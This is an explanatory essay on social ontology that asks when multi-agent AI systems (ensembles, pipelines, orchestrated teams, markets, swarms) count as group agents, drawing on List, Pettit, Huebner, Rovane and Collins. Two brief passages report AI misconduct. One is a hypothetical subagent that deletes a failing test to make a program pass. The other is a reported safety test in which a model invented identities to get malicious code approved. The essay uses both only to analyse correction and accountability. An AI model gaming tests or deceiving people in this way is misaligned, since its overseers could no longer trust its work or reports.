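# Group agents and mere aggregates: when a collection of AI systems counts as an agent

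## What is a group agent, and what is a mere aggregate?

An agent is a system that pursues goals in light of how it represents the world. The definition does not require it to be human or conscious. A group agent is a collective of agents that also has its own goals and representations, and acts on them. Firms, courts, universities and states are the usual examples. An aggregate is a collection of interacting agents that has no goals or representations of its own, however orderly its overall behaviour. The people walking along a street at a given moment are an aggregate.

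The distinction between group agents and mere aggregates belongs to social ontology, the branch of philosophy that studies what groups and institutions are. Philosophers developed it for groups of people, largely to decide whom to blame when a group does harm. It is now also useful for classifying collections of AI systems. Developers run these systems in teams, combine their answers by vote and have them trade with one another, and it is not obvious which of these collections are agents themselves and which only contain agents.

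### Four things that ordinary talk runs together

People say that a firm wants to enter a market, that the bond market is unsettled, that a generation has lost interest in politics, and that some bathers saved a swimmer. Each statement has a collective as its subject and a verb that would also fit a person. But the philosopher Philip Pettit, who developed one of the leading theories of group agency with Christian List, thinks that unlike the firm, the market, the generation and the bathers are not group agents. The reasons differ from case to case.

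The sentence "A generation has lost interest" summarizes many facts about individuals, such as how many of them vote or join a party. Someone who already knew all of those facts would learn nothing more from the sentence, and it can be true even if the individuals have never met.

The unsettled bond market is an unintended pattern. Its members affect one another, as when a trader sells because others are selling, the price drops, and the drop prompts more sales. Describing the traders without these reactions would not explain the swings. But the traders do not aim at the turbulence, and most of them would probably prefer calm.

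The bathers are performing a joint action, in which several agents do something together on purpose. The philosopher John Searle used two cases to distinguish joint action from an unintended pattern. When rain starts, picnickers in a park all run to the same shelter, each to keep dry. A dance troupe runs to the same shelter because the run is part of its routine. An onlooker might see identical movements, but only the dancers are doing something together. Michael Bratman, another philosopher of action, tried to define the intention the dancers share. In his formula, as quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Responsibility*, two people share an intention to do something when each intends that they do it, each intends that they do it because of both their intentions and through plans that mesh, and both of these facts are common knowledge between them. Plans can mesh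 without being the same. If two people are painting a house, and one cares about the price of the paint while the other cares about which shop it comes from, their plans mesh as long as some purchase satisfies both. If one insists on red all over and the other on blue, their plans do not mesh.

Every intention in Bratman's formula belongs to one of the two people, and the formula includes no further mind or agent. The same holds on the beach, where one bather swims out, another holds the rope, and both go back to their towels when the swimmer in trouble is safe. No plans remain to settle what "they" would do about the next swimmer. Pettit reserves group agency for people who combine to pursue shared goals across varied scenarios, and a single rescue does not meet that description.

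A firm is a serious candidate for group agency. It has forecasts, a budget and a strategy, changes the strategy when the forecasts turn out wrong, and carries on when a manager resigns. Economists routinely model it as one rational actor. The philosopher Christian List suggests in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* that a profit-maximising firm may fit the textbook picture of a self-interested utility-maximiser better than any human does.

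### Why a strike is not yet a group agent

The distinction between joint action and group agency is the hardest of these to see, because joint action can be large, disciplined and effective. List counts workers on strike and villagers who cooperate to provide a public good as examples of joint action. He grants that the participants bring about an effect together, gain from cooperating and may share intentions, but he holds that the agents are still the individuals, not the group.

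This is because List ascribes agency to a collective only where observers need the ascription to make sense of what the collective does. Ascribing agency to the pedestrians on a street would explain nothing. A strike needs more explanation, but the workers' own attitudes seem to provide it. Each has a grievance, expects the others to stay out, and intends that they stay out together. Treating the strike as a further agent with its own beliefs would not improve the explanation. The trade union that calls the strike is a separate and much better candidate for agency, since it has a constitution, an elected executive and a policy that outlives any one dispute.

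Joint action is often part of group agency, as List also points out, since a board has to meet and vote before the firm can do anything. But it may not be necessary. Daniel Shussett, in *Group Agency*, reports that List and Pettit allow for group agents that arise without any joint intention among the members, and that in some groups, such as a terrorist cell, members may not even know of one another's existence. If that is right, a group agent can exist without its members intending anything together, just as people can act together without forming a group agent.

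Not everyone draws the line where List does. Margaret Gilbert holds that people who jointly commit to doing something "as a body" form what she calls a plural subject, and that two people out for a walk together can be one. Deborah Tollefsen's classification, which Shussett sets out, accommodates such cases by distinguishing three kinds of group: aggregative groups, whose members only share some property; plural groups of Gilbert's sort; and corporate groups, which have a structure, a way of making decisions and an identity that survives changes of membership. Shussett also notes that writers switch between "joint", "shared", "collective" and "group" agency, often using "joint" for small groups and "collective" for big ones. But size doesn't reliably distinguish the bathers from the firm, since a firm may have three employees and a strike may have ten thousand participants.

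### Where the contrast comes from

The modern debate goes back to 1970, when Virginia Held asked whether a random collection of individuals can be morally responsible. Her central case is a handful of strangers in a subway car who watch an assault and do nothing. Held answered that such a collection can be responsible for failing to act as a group, and that its members are sometimes responsible for not forming an organised group.

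Peter French introduced the standard terms for this contrast in 1984. French defined an aggregate collectivity as "merely a collection of people", which becomes a different collection whenever its members change. A conglomerate collectivity, such as a club, a university or an army, stays the same while members come and go. French argued that conglomerates have intentions of their own because they have decision procedures, enforced standards of conduct and defined roles. Petersson (2007), in *Collective Omissions and Responsibility*, observes that most later writers start from some version of this contrast.

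French's membership test does not quite measure what a theory of group agency needs. A traffic jam also outlasts the cars in it at any moment, and nobody thinks it has goals. Raymond Pfeiffer, in *The Central Distinction in the Theory of Corporate Moral Personhood*, criticised French's scheme on other grounds. One of French's aggregates was the group of neighbours who, as the story went, watched passively while Kitty Genovese was murdered in New York. Pfeiffer imagined a woman on the second floor who glances up at a man on the third, sees him do nothing and does nothing herself. That is already a rudimentary way of reaching a common decision, and the building may well have had informal standards and influential residents too. Pfeiffer concluded that French's features mark at best a difference of degree. His example shows that "has a decision procedure" is too vague a criterion for classifying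 groups unless we specify what the procedure must achieve, though it does not show that the neighbours had a goal as a group.

Torbjörn Tännsjö drops the contrast, proposing that any set of individuals may count as a collective agent, whose beliefs and desires are just the list of its members' beliefs and desires. Petersson replies that the list does not explain what the group does. The same members with the same attitudes will do one thing if a dictator decides, another if they need unanimity, and perhaps a third if the majority rules. The explanation therefore needs something besides the members' attitudes, and the strangers in the subway car seem to lack it. Schmid (2016), in *Collective Responsibilities of Random Collections*, considers the main candidates and finds that the strangers have no joint commitment, no single rational perspective and no established decision procedure. Schmid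 nevertheless thinks that they can be collectively to blame if they are aware of the failure as "ours", and takes this plural self-awareness, rather than organisation, to be central to collective agency.

### The parts of a multi-agent AI system

In the human cases it is already clear who the members are, but with AI systems we need to define a few terms before we can identify them.

A model is a trained neural network, in effect a large file of numbers that a computer uses to turn inputs into outputs. A language model takes in text and produces text. A running instance is one episode of computation with a model, and its context is the text it has received and produced so far. A company can run thousands of instances of the same model at once, and none can access another's context unless someone builds a channel between them.

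Developers call an instance of a model an agent when they connect it to tools, such as a web browser or a command line, and run it in a loop. The model selects an action, ordinary software carries it out and adds the result to the context, and the cycle repeats until the task is done. This usage is looser than the philosophical one. List accepts that artificial systems can be agents in the full sense, but adds that some of the more limited ones are perhaps better viewed as advanced tools.

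An orchestrator is an AI agent that divides a task and assigns the parts, and a subagent is an agent started to carry out one part. A subagent often begins with little in its context beyond its instructions, and it sends back a report when it finishes. A pipeline is a fixed sequence of AI components in which each passes its output to the next. Shared state is the set of records that several agents read and write, such as a task list, a plan, a memory file or a code repository. A team relies on these records for much of its coordination, because agents can learn what the others have found only through a message or a record.

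We therefore can't count agents by counting models. The members of a team can all run on one model, or they can run on several models from rival companies.

Five collections built from such parts cover most of the ground between a crowd and a firm:

- A voting ensemble: nine instances of a language model receive the same question and answer it without access to each other's work. A short program counts the answers and returns the most common one.
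- A fixed pipeline: one component extracts the facts from an insurance claim, the next checks them against the policy, and a third drafts the reply. The developer has set the order in advance, and no component can send work back.
- An orchestrated team: an orchestrator receives a request to repair a large program, writes a plan into a shared file and starts subagents on the parts. It reads their reports, revises the plan and starts more subagents until the repair is complete.
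- A market of trading agents: several hundred AI agents, each working for a different owner, buy and sell computing time. Prices move with their bids, and no participant sets the overall allocation.
- A robot swarm: hundreds of small robots follow the same simple rules, and each senses only its nearest neighbours. Together they gather scattered objects into one heap, although no robot holds a map of the whole area and no central controller directs them.

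### What turns on the answer

Researchers on multi-agent systems have mostly studied how the agents interact. List wrote in 2021 that they had paid less attention to whether the system as a whole becomes an agent. The answer affects whether people should look at the individual members or the whole system when they want to predict its behavior, test it, correct it or hold someone accountable for it.

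To predict what an aggregate will do, one needs to know its members and the rules by which they interact. With a group agent, someone who knows its goals and what information it has can often predict what it will do next without knowing which member will do it. Tests of single members can miss problems in either kind of collection, since well-behaved traders can still produce a market crash. Testers therefore look for bad feedback between members, and in a group agent they also have to look for a bad goal or a false belief that belongs to the whole group.

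The difference is clearest when something needs correcting. Suppose an AI team is told to make a program pass its tests, and one subagent deletes the test that keeps failing. If the deletion was that subagent's own doing, replacing the subagent or rewriting its instructions may be enough. But if the team's plan and records made deletion the natural next step, a replacement will probably do the same, so the plan, or the process that produced it, needs to change.

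Assigning accountability is already difficult with a single AI system. Fourie (2026), in *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems*, discusses a test by the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute in which Anthropic's Mythos 5 model invented several identities and tried to persuade a software maintainer to approve malicious code. Fourie also writes that, in other incidents that OpenAI and Anthropic themselves disclosed, nobody has ascribed the AI systems' unauthorised actions to any particular agent, neither the company as a whole nor the developers who set up the test environment. When a team of AI agents does the harm, there are more candidates: the subagent that took the last step, the orchestrator that assigned it, the developer, the company that ran the team, and possibly the team itself. The team is a candidate only if it is an agent, and even then it might not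 be the kind that can bear blame.

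## What beliefs, goals and processing must the group have?

In their 2011 book *Group Agency*, List and Pettit set three conditions for being an agent, which List restated ten years later. They apply equally to people, animals, machines and groups. An agent must have representational states, which encode how things are, and motivational states, which encode how it would like things to be. It must also be able to act on its environment on the basis of both, pursuing its goals in line with its beliefs. List's example is a person who believes that there is tea in the kitchen, wants some, and goes to the kitchen. This takes some processing, because the person has to combine the belief with the desire, and neither alone would lead them to go.

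Representational and motivational states can have the same content. Suppose a ferry company's records list 40,000 passengers for July, but only 30,000 people book. The company will lower the figure if it is a forecast, but will keep it and cut fares to attract more passengers if it is a target. The records may not show which it is, so one has to look at how the company responds to the shortfall.

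### The tidying robot

List and Pettit's first example of an agent is a robot. *Five elements of group agency* (Pettit 2023) describes a version whose only goal is to stand objects upright on a table top. Its receptors continually scan the table for bottles, cups and glasses. When someone lays a bottle on its side, the scan changes an internal state, which then steers the robot's wheels towards the bottle and adjusts its grip to the bottle's size and shape. Once the bottle is upright, the state changes again and the robot stops.

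The internal state counts as a representation because it varies with the bottle's position and shapes what the robot does to the bottle. A scratch on the casing may reliably indicate a collision, but it is not a representation for the robot because it doesn't affect what the robot does. The goal stays the same as representations change, and it determines which movement each representation leads to. If an engineer reversed the goal so that the robot laid objects flat, the robot would act when it saw an upright bottle instead of staying idle.

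Pettit allows the robot to make mistakes. In bad light it may misrepresent a fallen bottle as upright. It may also see a bottle at the edge of the table correctly and have the right goal, but fail in execution and knock the bottle to the floor. Pettit requires only that the robot form accurate representations and act on them successfully most of the time in normal circumstances.

Pettit finds it implausible to call a sunflower an agent, even though it reliably turns to face the sun, because it copes only with changes in the sun's angle. The robot keeps to its goal across differences in the size, shape, distance and direction of the objects. The sunflower lacks what Pettit calls purposive flexibility. He gives no measure of this flexibility, and says only that an agent must cope with variations that are intuitively more significant than those the sunflower deals with.

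The same requirement excludes the rescuers on the beach, who had no plans beyond the one rescue. A company or a church has procedures for making plans in new situations. It also has a way of updating its attitudes that continues to work when the staff change.

### Robustness, puppets and look-up tables

Pettit also says that an attitude must be robust in two ways. It is internally robust if it has its usual effects however the system realises it. Suppose the ferry company believes its fuel supplier is unreliable. The belief might consist in a board minute, a flag in the purchasing software, or a warning that older managers pass on to newer ones. If the company would hold a reserve of fuel in any of these cases, the belief explains the reserve. But if the reserve depends on one clerk's private caution and would disappear when the clerk retired, we should attribute the belief to the clerk and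 not the company.

Situational robustness means that the attitude forms, lapses and guides action as circumstances vary. The company should come to distrust the supplier after several missed deliveries and stop after a few years of punctual ones. While it lasts, the distrust should also affect decisions other than holding the reserve, such as whether to ask for penalty clauses. If the company still holds the reserve long after changing suppliers, only because all its manuals prescribe one, the habit is internally robust but not situationally robust.

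Pettit does not count a remote-controlled puppet or a machine that works from a look-up table as an agent, even though either might behave just like one. *Two theories of group agency* (Strohmaier, 2019) recounts Christopher Peacocke's version of the puppet, a human body without a brain. A radio transmitter controls its nerves, and a computer on Mars calculates its movements so well that it behaves like an ordinary person. Ned Block imagined the look-up machine, which converses by finding the whole conversation so far in a vast list and giving the sensible reply that its programmers stored beside it. If a speaker could choose among only 1,000 remarks at each turn, the list would need 10<sup>30</sup> entries for the tenth turn alone. Nobody could build such a machine, but we can still ask whether it would have beliefs.

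The states that track the puppet's surroundings and direct its movements are in the computer on Mars. The body alone is therefore not an agent, though the body and the computer together may be.

The look-up table is inside the machine, but nothing in it functions as a belief. When a driver believes that the road is icy, that one state makes her slow down, warn her passenger and set out earlier the next day. In a table, these three responses would be separate entries. A programmer could change one without changing the other two, and nothing in the machine would detect the conflict.

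Both exclusions depend on what happens inside the system. This fits awkwardly with a remark Shussett quotes from List and Pettit's book, that a system's interaction with its environment determines which attitudes we should ascribe to it. Philosophers still dispute whether outward behaviour could be enough.

Many AI systems have scripted components, and some of these resemble small look-up tables. In an insurance pipeline, a component might send every claim above a fixed sum to a human and approve the rest. It is hard to see this component as an agent, because its programmer has already decided what it will do with every claim. But someone programmed the tidying robot too, so being programmed can't be what disqualifies a component. The difference is that the robot's programmer gave it a way to work out what to do from the state of the table, whereas the insurance programmer specified each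 response in advance.

A component that runs on a language model can respond to claims that nobody anticipated, so it is not a look-up table. It may still be close to a puppet if an orchestrator controls its every step. A larger system can be an agent even if some of its parts are scripted, just as a court can be an agent even though it uses a filing system. Its agency depends on whether the system as a whole has states that track its circumstances and redirect its parts.

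### Writing out the role of a group belief

Functionalism is an attempt to say exactly what makes a state a belief or a desire. Strohmaier formulates its central principle as the claim that an entity has propositional attitudes if and only if some of its states have the appropriate functional profiles. A propositional attitude is a state, such as a belief, desire or intention, whose content is that something is the case, for example that it is raining. A functional profile specifies in full a state's causal role, which is its pattern of causes and effects, including what brings it about, which other states it produces, and what behaviour it leads to in combination with them.

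There is a risk of circularity here, because what a belief leads people to do depends on what they want, and what a desire leads them to do depends on what they believe. Functionalists avoid it by writing down the whole theory of beliefs and desires and replacing each mental term with a variable. The result, called a Ramsey sentence, contains no mental terms. Strohmaier sketches the belief that it is raining as a state *x* that responds appropriately to evidence of rain and, together with other relevant states, leads to carrying an umbrella. The desire to stay dry is one of those other states, so it needs its own variable and description.

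Strohmaier suggests that a corporation could have a state of this kind, and that entering a market might be part of the role of believing that there is profit to be made in it. Suppose that the ferry company is considering a new route to an island. A fuller specification might then state that the company believes the route would be profitable if and only if it has internal states *x* and *y* such that:

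- *x* arises when surveys, trial sailings or a rival's accounts indicate that the route would bring in more than it costs, and lapses when they indicate the opposite;
- *y* moves the company towards whatever its other states, including *x*, link to a surplus, and away from whatever they link to a loss;
- *x* and *y* together cause the company to open the route, unless some further state blocks this, such as the state that arises when all its ships are in use;
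- *x*, *y* and that blocking state together cause the company to look for a ship to hire;
- *x* and *y* have these effects whichever records, routines or people realise them.

Here *x* is the belief and *y* is the desire for profit, although neither word appears in the list. The condition about evidence is needed because opening the route would not by itself show what the company believed. It might have opened the route to please a government minister, but then it would probably not cancel the plan when the trial sailings lost money. The last condition is Pettit's internal robustness.

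None of this mentions neurons, so Strohmaier thinks functionalism is a natural view for defenders of group agency. The hard part, in Strohmaier's view, is writing profiles that fit the right groups and individuals and nothing else.

### Huebner's demand for distributed processing

The philosopher Bryce Huebner is also a functionalist, but he asks for more. In *Macrocognition* (2014), he holds that we should posit collective mentality only where specialised subroutines work together to produce skilful, goal-directed behaviour. The group's behaviour must make sense as that of a rational agent, and a network of connected computational systems must also be jointly responsible for it. Blomberg, in a 2014 review of the book, takes Huebner to reason that this is the most plausible general account of how minds work, so a group with a mind should work in the same way.

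Huebner adds three restrictions. We should not posit a collective mind where an organisation exists to achieve the goals of a few powerful or intelligent people, or where the collective behaviour comes from individuals following simple rules, as in a traffic jam. We also should not posit one where the members already have the same kind of capacity we are ascribing to the group and the group's computations are no more sophisticated than theirs.

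These restrictions exclude any group that merely relays the thought of one member. In a forecasting office, for example, one economist might work out next year's inflation while eleven colleagues check the spelling, draw the charts and send the report to clients. The economist does all of the forecasting, and we gain nothing by supposing that the office does some too. This holds even though the office's forecasts respond to evidence and, from outside, it may look just like an office in which twelve people share the analysis.

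Huebner's own example of a qualifying group is a navigation team that the anthropologist Edwin Hutchins studied on a US Navy ship in the 1980s. When the ship was near land, a team of about five people had to work out its position every few minutes. Two of them each sighted a landmark through a telescopic device and reported its direction by telephone to a third, who wrote the readings in a log. A fourth drew the lines of sight on a chart, and the ship was where the lines crossed. Each step was trivial for the person doing it, but together the steps computed the ship's position.

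Some of Huebner's other verdicts are more surprising. In a 2015 review of *Macrocognition*, Wringe reports that Huebner recognises collective mentality in particle physics at institutions such as CERN but not in molecular biology. Huebner also denies it to the Manhattan Project scientists at Oak Ridge, because the organisation served J. Robert Oppenheimer's goals. Carol Rovane had treated the same scientists as an interesting case of group agency, since they often deliberated from the point of view of the whole project. Even the committees that List and Pettit regard as group agents fail Huebner's test. If a panel of judges votes on the separate issues in a case and infers its verdict from the results, it does nothing that a single judge could not do alone.

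These seem too strict as conditions on agency. The tidying robot is an agent even though its designer chose its goal. Wringe argues that people who have to deal with an organisation like Oak Ridge may sensibly treat it as an agent, even if Oppenheimer's goals explain why it was organised as it was. Blomberg reads the restriction more narrowly, as excluding an organisation only if all of its intelligence comes from the deliberation of a few people. The forecasting office still fails on this reading, but Oak Ridge might pass, since its scientists presumably had to solve many problems that Oppenheimer had not thought through.

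Blomberg also doubts that a corporation needs any particular cognitive architecture to be a responsible person, as long as it reliably responds to other agents in appropriate ways. So it seems better to weaken Huebner's demand and require only that the group's processing add something that no single member's thinking supplies. A panel of judges can meet this condition if its verdict depends on how it combines their votes.

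### Are the conditions too easy to meet?

A thermostat seems to meet all three of List and Pettit's conditions. A metal strip bends as the room gets colder, a dial sets the target temperature, and together they switch the heating on. A household cistern seems to meet them too, because its float rises with the water and shuts the valve at a set height. If these devices are agents, a group can very easily be one too. A residents' association whose only activity is salting the paths whenever the forecast is below freezing would qualify, although it does little more than a thermostat does.

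Huebner (2008), in *Distributing cognition*, raises the same problem by comparing his cat with a thermostat. The cat paws at his face when her bowl is empty and meows when he opens the cupboard where he keeps her treats, and he is confident that she has beliefs and desires. People also say that a thermostat "thinks" the room is colder than it is, but they do not mean it literally. Huebner asks whether our talk about groups is more like our talk about the cat or about the thermostat. He does not think that the usefulness of such talk for prediction and explanation can settle the question.

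Pettit's flexibility requirement offers a partial reply. If someone holds a candle under the thermostat, the heating stays off while the room freezes, because the thermostat has no other way to measure the temperature. It also has no other way to warm the room if the boiler fails. Requiring beliefs to have a detailed functional profile supports the same reply. The ferry company's belief about the island route combines with its other states to produce new plans, such as hiring a ship, but the thermostat's bent strip can only work the switch.

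This excludes the cistern but does not set a sharp boundary. Pettit accepts that an agent can have just one goal, so the tidying robot differs from the thermostat only in how much variation it can handle. The residents' association is a doubtful case for the same reason. It would be a better candidate if it could also notice that the salt had run out and decide to close the paths.

Block argued in 1978 that functionalism is too permissive in another way. He imagined the people of China organised to play the roles of the parts of a brain. This system is by stipulation as complex as a brain, so the flexibility requirement does not exclude it. But Block mainly doubted whether such a system would have any experiences, which List and Pettit's conditions do not require.

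### Do groups only borrow their members' thoughts?

Another objection is that any representations in a group belong to its members. The crossed lines on the navigation chart stand for the ship's position because the plotter, who draws them, interprets them that way. Likewise, a company's minutes would mean nothing if nobody could read them. If a group's records get all their meaning from its members, perhaps the group has no representational states of its own.

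Huebner replied in his dissertation that the representations in a person's mind also often depend on representations in lower-level subsystems, and that collective representations can arise in a similar way. In *Macrocognition* he applies this to the plotter, whose interpretation of the chart depends partly on representations in the brain and partly on shared standards for drawing and reading charts. If such dependence meant that the team did not represent the ship's position, then the plotter would not represent it either.

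Blomberg finds much of this convincing. He accepts that the lines can be both something the plotter reads and a step in the team's own processing. But he thinks this shows only that the team represents the ship's position in the sense that honeybee dances represent food sites for the colony. To represent the position as the plotter does, the team itself would have to be sensitive to the standards that give the lines their meaning. Blomberg would look for evidence of that in the team's dealings with other agents. One example, though not his, is whether the team corrects its chart when another ship disputes its position.

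Ludwig (2015) concedes less, arguing in *Is Distributed Cognition Group Level Cognition?* that various examples offered as evidence of group cognition, many of them from Georg Theiner, Colin Allen and Robert Goldstone, establish nothing of substance. The comparison with the brain does have a gap, because the plotter knows where the ship is and no neuron does. We may therefore be able to explain what the team achieves by describing what the plotter knows and how the others helped.

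That explanation fails when the group reaches a conclusion that none of its members accepts. Suppose the ferry company's planning process combines the engineers' cost estimate with the sales staff's demand estimate and concludes that the island route would be profitable. The engineers and sales staff know only their own figures, and every director privately doubts the conclusion, but the company opens the route because of it and would have cancelled if the figures had been worse. The members supplied the evidence and the language, but the company cannot have got the belief from them, because none of them holds it. The words in the company's records do get their meaning from a shared language, but so do the words in a director's diary, and the opinions in the diary are still the director's own.

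## How do many members come to decide as one?

A group may have states that work as beliefs and desires should and still fail to act as one agent, because the states conflict. Suppose the ferry company's sales office believes that a new ship will start on the island route in May, and sells tickets for it. The engineers believe that the same ship will spend May in dry dock, and they pay for the dock. Both beliefs rest on evidence and lead to sensible preparations, but in May the passengers have no ship. If nothing in the company ever brings the two beliefs together, the question of what the company expected has no good answer.

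Individuals have conflicting beliefs too. Someone who accepts two dinner invitations for the same evening is in much the same position as the company. But when she notices the conflict, she recognizes her mistake and cancels one of the dinners.

### Rational unity and the collective point of view

Carol Rovane treats that kind of reaction as the mark of an agent. In her view, an agent exists wherever there is a commitment to meeting the requirements of rationality, whether the commitment covers one human life, part of one, or parts of several. She names three specific requirements:

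- Consistency: an agent ought to resolve conflicts among its beliefs. The ferry company ought to settle whether the ship will be at sea or in dock.
- Closure: an agent ought to accept what its attitudes imply. If the company believes that no ship may sail without a valid safety certificate, and that one ship's certificate expires on Sunday, it ought to accept that this ship cannot sail on Monday.
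- Transitivity: an agent ought to rank its options without going in a circle. If the company prefers repairing an engine to replacing it, and replacing it to leasing another ship, it ought to prefer repairing to leasing. If it preferred leasing to repairing, it would always have a reason to switch, whatever it had just chosen.

These serve a more general requirement to work out what would be best in light of everything the agent thinks, and then do it. An agent that manages this has what Rovane calls overall rational unity. No agent manages it completely, but an agent can still be committed to it as long as it treats its failures as grounds for criticising itself. Rovane thinks people take on this commitment, rather than being born with it, because some project, such as a career, requires their thoughts and actions to fit together. A group can take it on for the same reason.

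"Everything the agent thinks" needs a boundary. A person can disagree with a neighbour without being irrational, because she does not have to reconcile her beliefs with the neighbour's. The attitudes that have to fit together make up a single point of view. When they are spread over several members, the group has a collective point of view, one body of attitudes from which it deliberates and acts. The members need not share any experiences, and Rovane distinguishes this point of view from both consciousness and the bodily position from which a person sees and moves.

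Her example is a philosophy department that sets the requirements for its doctorate. The professors could argue and vote. But if a student asked why she had to meet some requirement, the only honest answer would be that the vote had gone that way. The department could instead collect every consideration its professors think relevant and work out what these support together. It would then have reasons to give the student, even if no single professor had reasoned in quite that way.

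Rovane also concludes that a professor's thoughts about the curriculum typically belong to the department's point of view and not to the professor's own, so that what remains is an agent slightly smaller than a human being. Few other philosophers accept this. List and Pettit, for example, hold that each human member remains a whole agent. Both sides agree that a group's point of view differs from those of its members, so the idea of a collective point of view does not depend on who is right.

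### Three reviewers and a patch

A small example shows how a conflict can arise in a group even when every member is consistent. Three AI agents are reviewing a patch, which is a change to a program that is meant to fix a bug. They all accept the same rule: the team must ship the patch if and only if the bug is reproduced, meaning that someone can make it appear on demand, and the fix passes its tests. They answer as follows:

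| | Bug reproduced? | Fix passes? | Ship? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A | yes | yes | yes |
| Reviewer B | yes | no | no |
| Reviewer C | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each reviewer has applied the rule correctly, but a majority accepts each condition and a majority refuses to ship, which the rule forbids. B and C also refuse for different reasons. B thinks the bug is real but the fix is bad, while C thinks the fix is good but nobody has reproduced the bug.

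The team can avoid the conflict by voting only on whether the bug is reproduced and whether the fix passes, then applying the rule to the results. Both conditions win by two votes to one, so the team ships the patch, although two of its three members would have refused. If the team votes on shipping first, it refuses, but it then has to reject the majority's view on at least one of the conditions, and the votes do not show which.

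*Arrow-Type Impossibility for Genuinely Modal Judgments* (2026) describes a procedure, devised by Peleg and Zamir, that fills this gap. The group takes the questions in a fixed order and decides each by majority, unless its earlier answers logically imply an answer, which it then adopts regardless of the vote. The three questions about the patch can come in six orders. In the two where shipping comes last, the team ships. In the other four it refuses, and it has to reject whichever condition comes last. Its stated reason is that the fix fails in two of those orders, and that nobody has reproduced the bug in the other two.

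List and Pettit also discuss a rule that selects the consistent set of answers with the fewest differences from the members' individual answers. The rule doesn't settle this case, because A's, B's and C's sets of answers each differ from four of the nine individual answers, which makes a three-way tie.

The same votes can therefore leave the team with any of three views about the patch, depending on its procedure. So when a group repairs such conflicts, its members' votes alone do not determine its attitudes. This does not settle whether individualism is false, because following the procedure may be just something that the members do.

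No cleverer way of counting would remove the problem. List and Pettit proved in 2002 that, for questions linked in this way, no voting rule can meet all of these conditions:

- it works for every combination of answers that consistent members might give;
- it always gives the group a complete and consistent set of answers;
- it gives every member equal weight;
- it settles each question only by the members' answers to that question, and in the same way for every question.

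Simple majority voting fails the second condition. Voting first on the conditions for shipping fails the fourth, because the team's answer about shipping then depends on votes about other questions.

The group can also require a larger majority and accept that some questions will stay open. With three linked questions, more than two-thirds of the members must support each answer. At least one member would then have to accept all three answers, and since no member is inconsistent, the answers cannot conflict. *Decision Protocols in Multi-Agent Large Language Model Conversations* (2026), which compares ways for AI agents to settle on an answer, includes a "supermajority" rule that requires 66% agreement, slightly below that threshold. Two reviewers out of three make 66.7%, so all three conflicting answers about the patch would pass under this rule. A threshold above two-thirds would prevent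 the conflict, but the team of three would then have to be unanimous and would reach no view.

### French's structure and Collins's three kinds of group

In real organisations, votes are only part of a larger arrangement, which Peter French called the corporate internal decision structure. In Fourie's summary, it consists of an organisational flow chart and a set of decision-making rules, which together turn the intentions and acts of individuals into a decision of the corporation. The chart lays out the roles and who answers to whom, and the rules let people recognise a decision as the corporation's own. If all the directors of the ferry company agree over dinner to buy a ship, the company has not decided to buy it until they agree to the purchase at a properly called board meeting.

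Manuel Velasquez objected that actions always originate in the members, and that the corporation merely carries out and shapes their intentions. The patch example suggests that this shaping can be substantial, since changing the order of the questions can reverse what the team does.

In *The Tripartite Model* (2019), the philosopher Stephanie Collins uses decision procedures to sort all groups into three kinds. A collective is a group of agents united under a group-level decision procedure that they operate rationally. The members of a coalition, such as environmentalists or the oil lobby, have no such procedure, but they openly share a goal and are disposed to respond to one another in pursuing it. Any other collection of agents, such as the people in a pub or "me, you, and Shakespeare", is a combination. Because her subject is moral duty, Collins also requires that a collective be able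 to attend to moral considerations, but she thinks nearly every group with a decision procedure can.

She sets three conditions for a procedure to belong to the group. First, the members must be committed to abiding by its results, at least as a strong presumption. Citizens who sometimes break the law can still meet this condition. Second, the procedure must draw on what the members do, such as voting or speaking in meetings, but work differently from how any member decides for herself. Third, carrying out the decisions must require actions by members that are also actions of the group. For example, a teacher who rejects evolution but teaches it because the state put it in the curriculum acts for the state as well as for herself.

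Collins's standard is easy to meet. Three friends at the beach who talk until they agree on where to have lunch are a collective. They may even agree on pizza that none of them wants, if each is trying to please the others and guesses wrongly what they would like. The sunbathers around them, who came separately and all prefer to keep their towels apart, are only a coalition. Each responds to the others, but they have no way of deciding anything together.

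Unlike the bathers who rescued a swimmer, the friends have a way of settling further questions after the first. Whether this gives them rational unity depends on how they use it. Suppose they spend their bus money on the pizza and later agree to go home by bus. If one of them points out the problem and they change the plan, their decisions belong to one point of view. If they treated each decision as a fresh start, they would hardly have a point of view, even with a procedure for deciding. Collins's requirement of rational operation covers this, since a group must resolve conflicts among its past attitudes, its present ones and new evidence.

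### Which procedures are enough?

The simplest way to avoid contradictions is to let one member decide. If reviewer A is a dictator, the team ships the patch, and its answers are consistent because A's are. Collins allows for dictatorial collectives and says that List and Pettit do not. The disagreement is easier to judge by looking at what the dictator does. If a ship owner uses the crew merely to carry out her private wishes, she does all the thinking, and the crew is her instrument rather than an agent. But a managing director may decide alone on the basis of the company's accounts, contracts and earlier plans, sometimes against her own preferences, and her successor would take up the same plans. In that case the company has a point of view, and the director keeps it consistent.

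A simple vote counts every member's opinion, but it does not resolve conflicts between one result and another. *Decision Protocols in Multi-Agent Large Language Model Conversations* includes more elaborate ballots, in which agents rank all the final answers, approve several of them, or divide up to 25 points among them. These ballots record more about each agent's opinion, but none of them compares the winning answer with what the group has already accepted. A vote only on whether to ship would hide the conflict between the reviewers without resolving it. The team would refuse to ship and, like Rovane's department, could give no reason except the vote count.

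Pettit prefers a vote with feedback and repair to a mechanical rule. The members see that the results conflict, discuss which answer to give up and vote again. In the patch case, B might show C a log in which the bug appears, or C might find that B ran the tests on the wrong version. The group then revises an answer for a reason. Collins, in *Duties of Group Agents and Group Members*, assumes that agency requires this kind of reasoning, in which a group examines whether its own beliefs and desires support or contradict one another.

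But members can also reach consistency by dropping awkward facts. *The Deliberative Illusion* (2026) tested groups of agents on everyday moral cases that a single language model had judged correctly when given the full facts. After discussion, the agents' final judgment was wrong in 19.2% of the cases, which the paper attributes to facts that dropped out along the way. Because the test left out every case the single model got wrong, it could not show discussion correcting that model's mistakes. It still shows that agreement and coherence are not enough. A repair has to respond to the evidence, or the result will not be a belief in the sense of the previous section, however well it fits with the group's other views.

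In the same study, the majority view after discussion usually matched the answer the underlying model gave when asked directly. This weakens the case that the discussion added anything, but does not settle the matter, because a group may have good reasons for reaching the same conclusion as one of its members.

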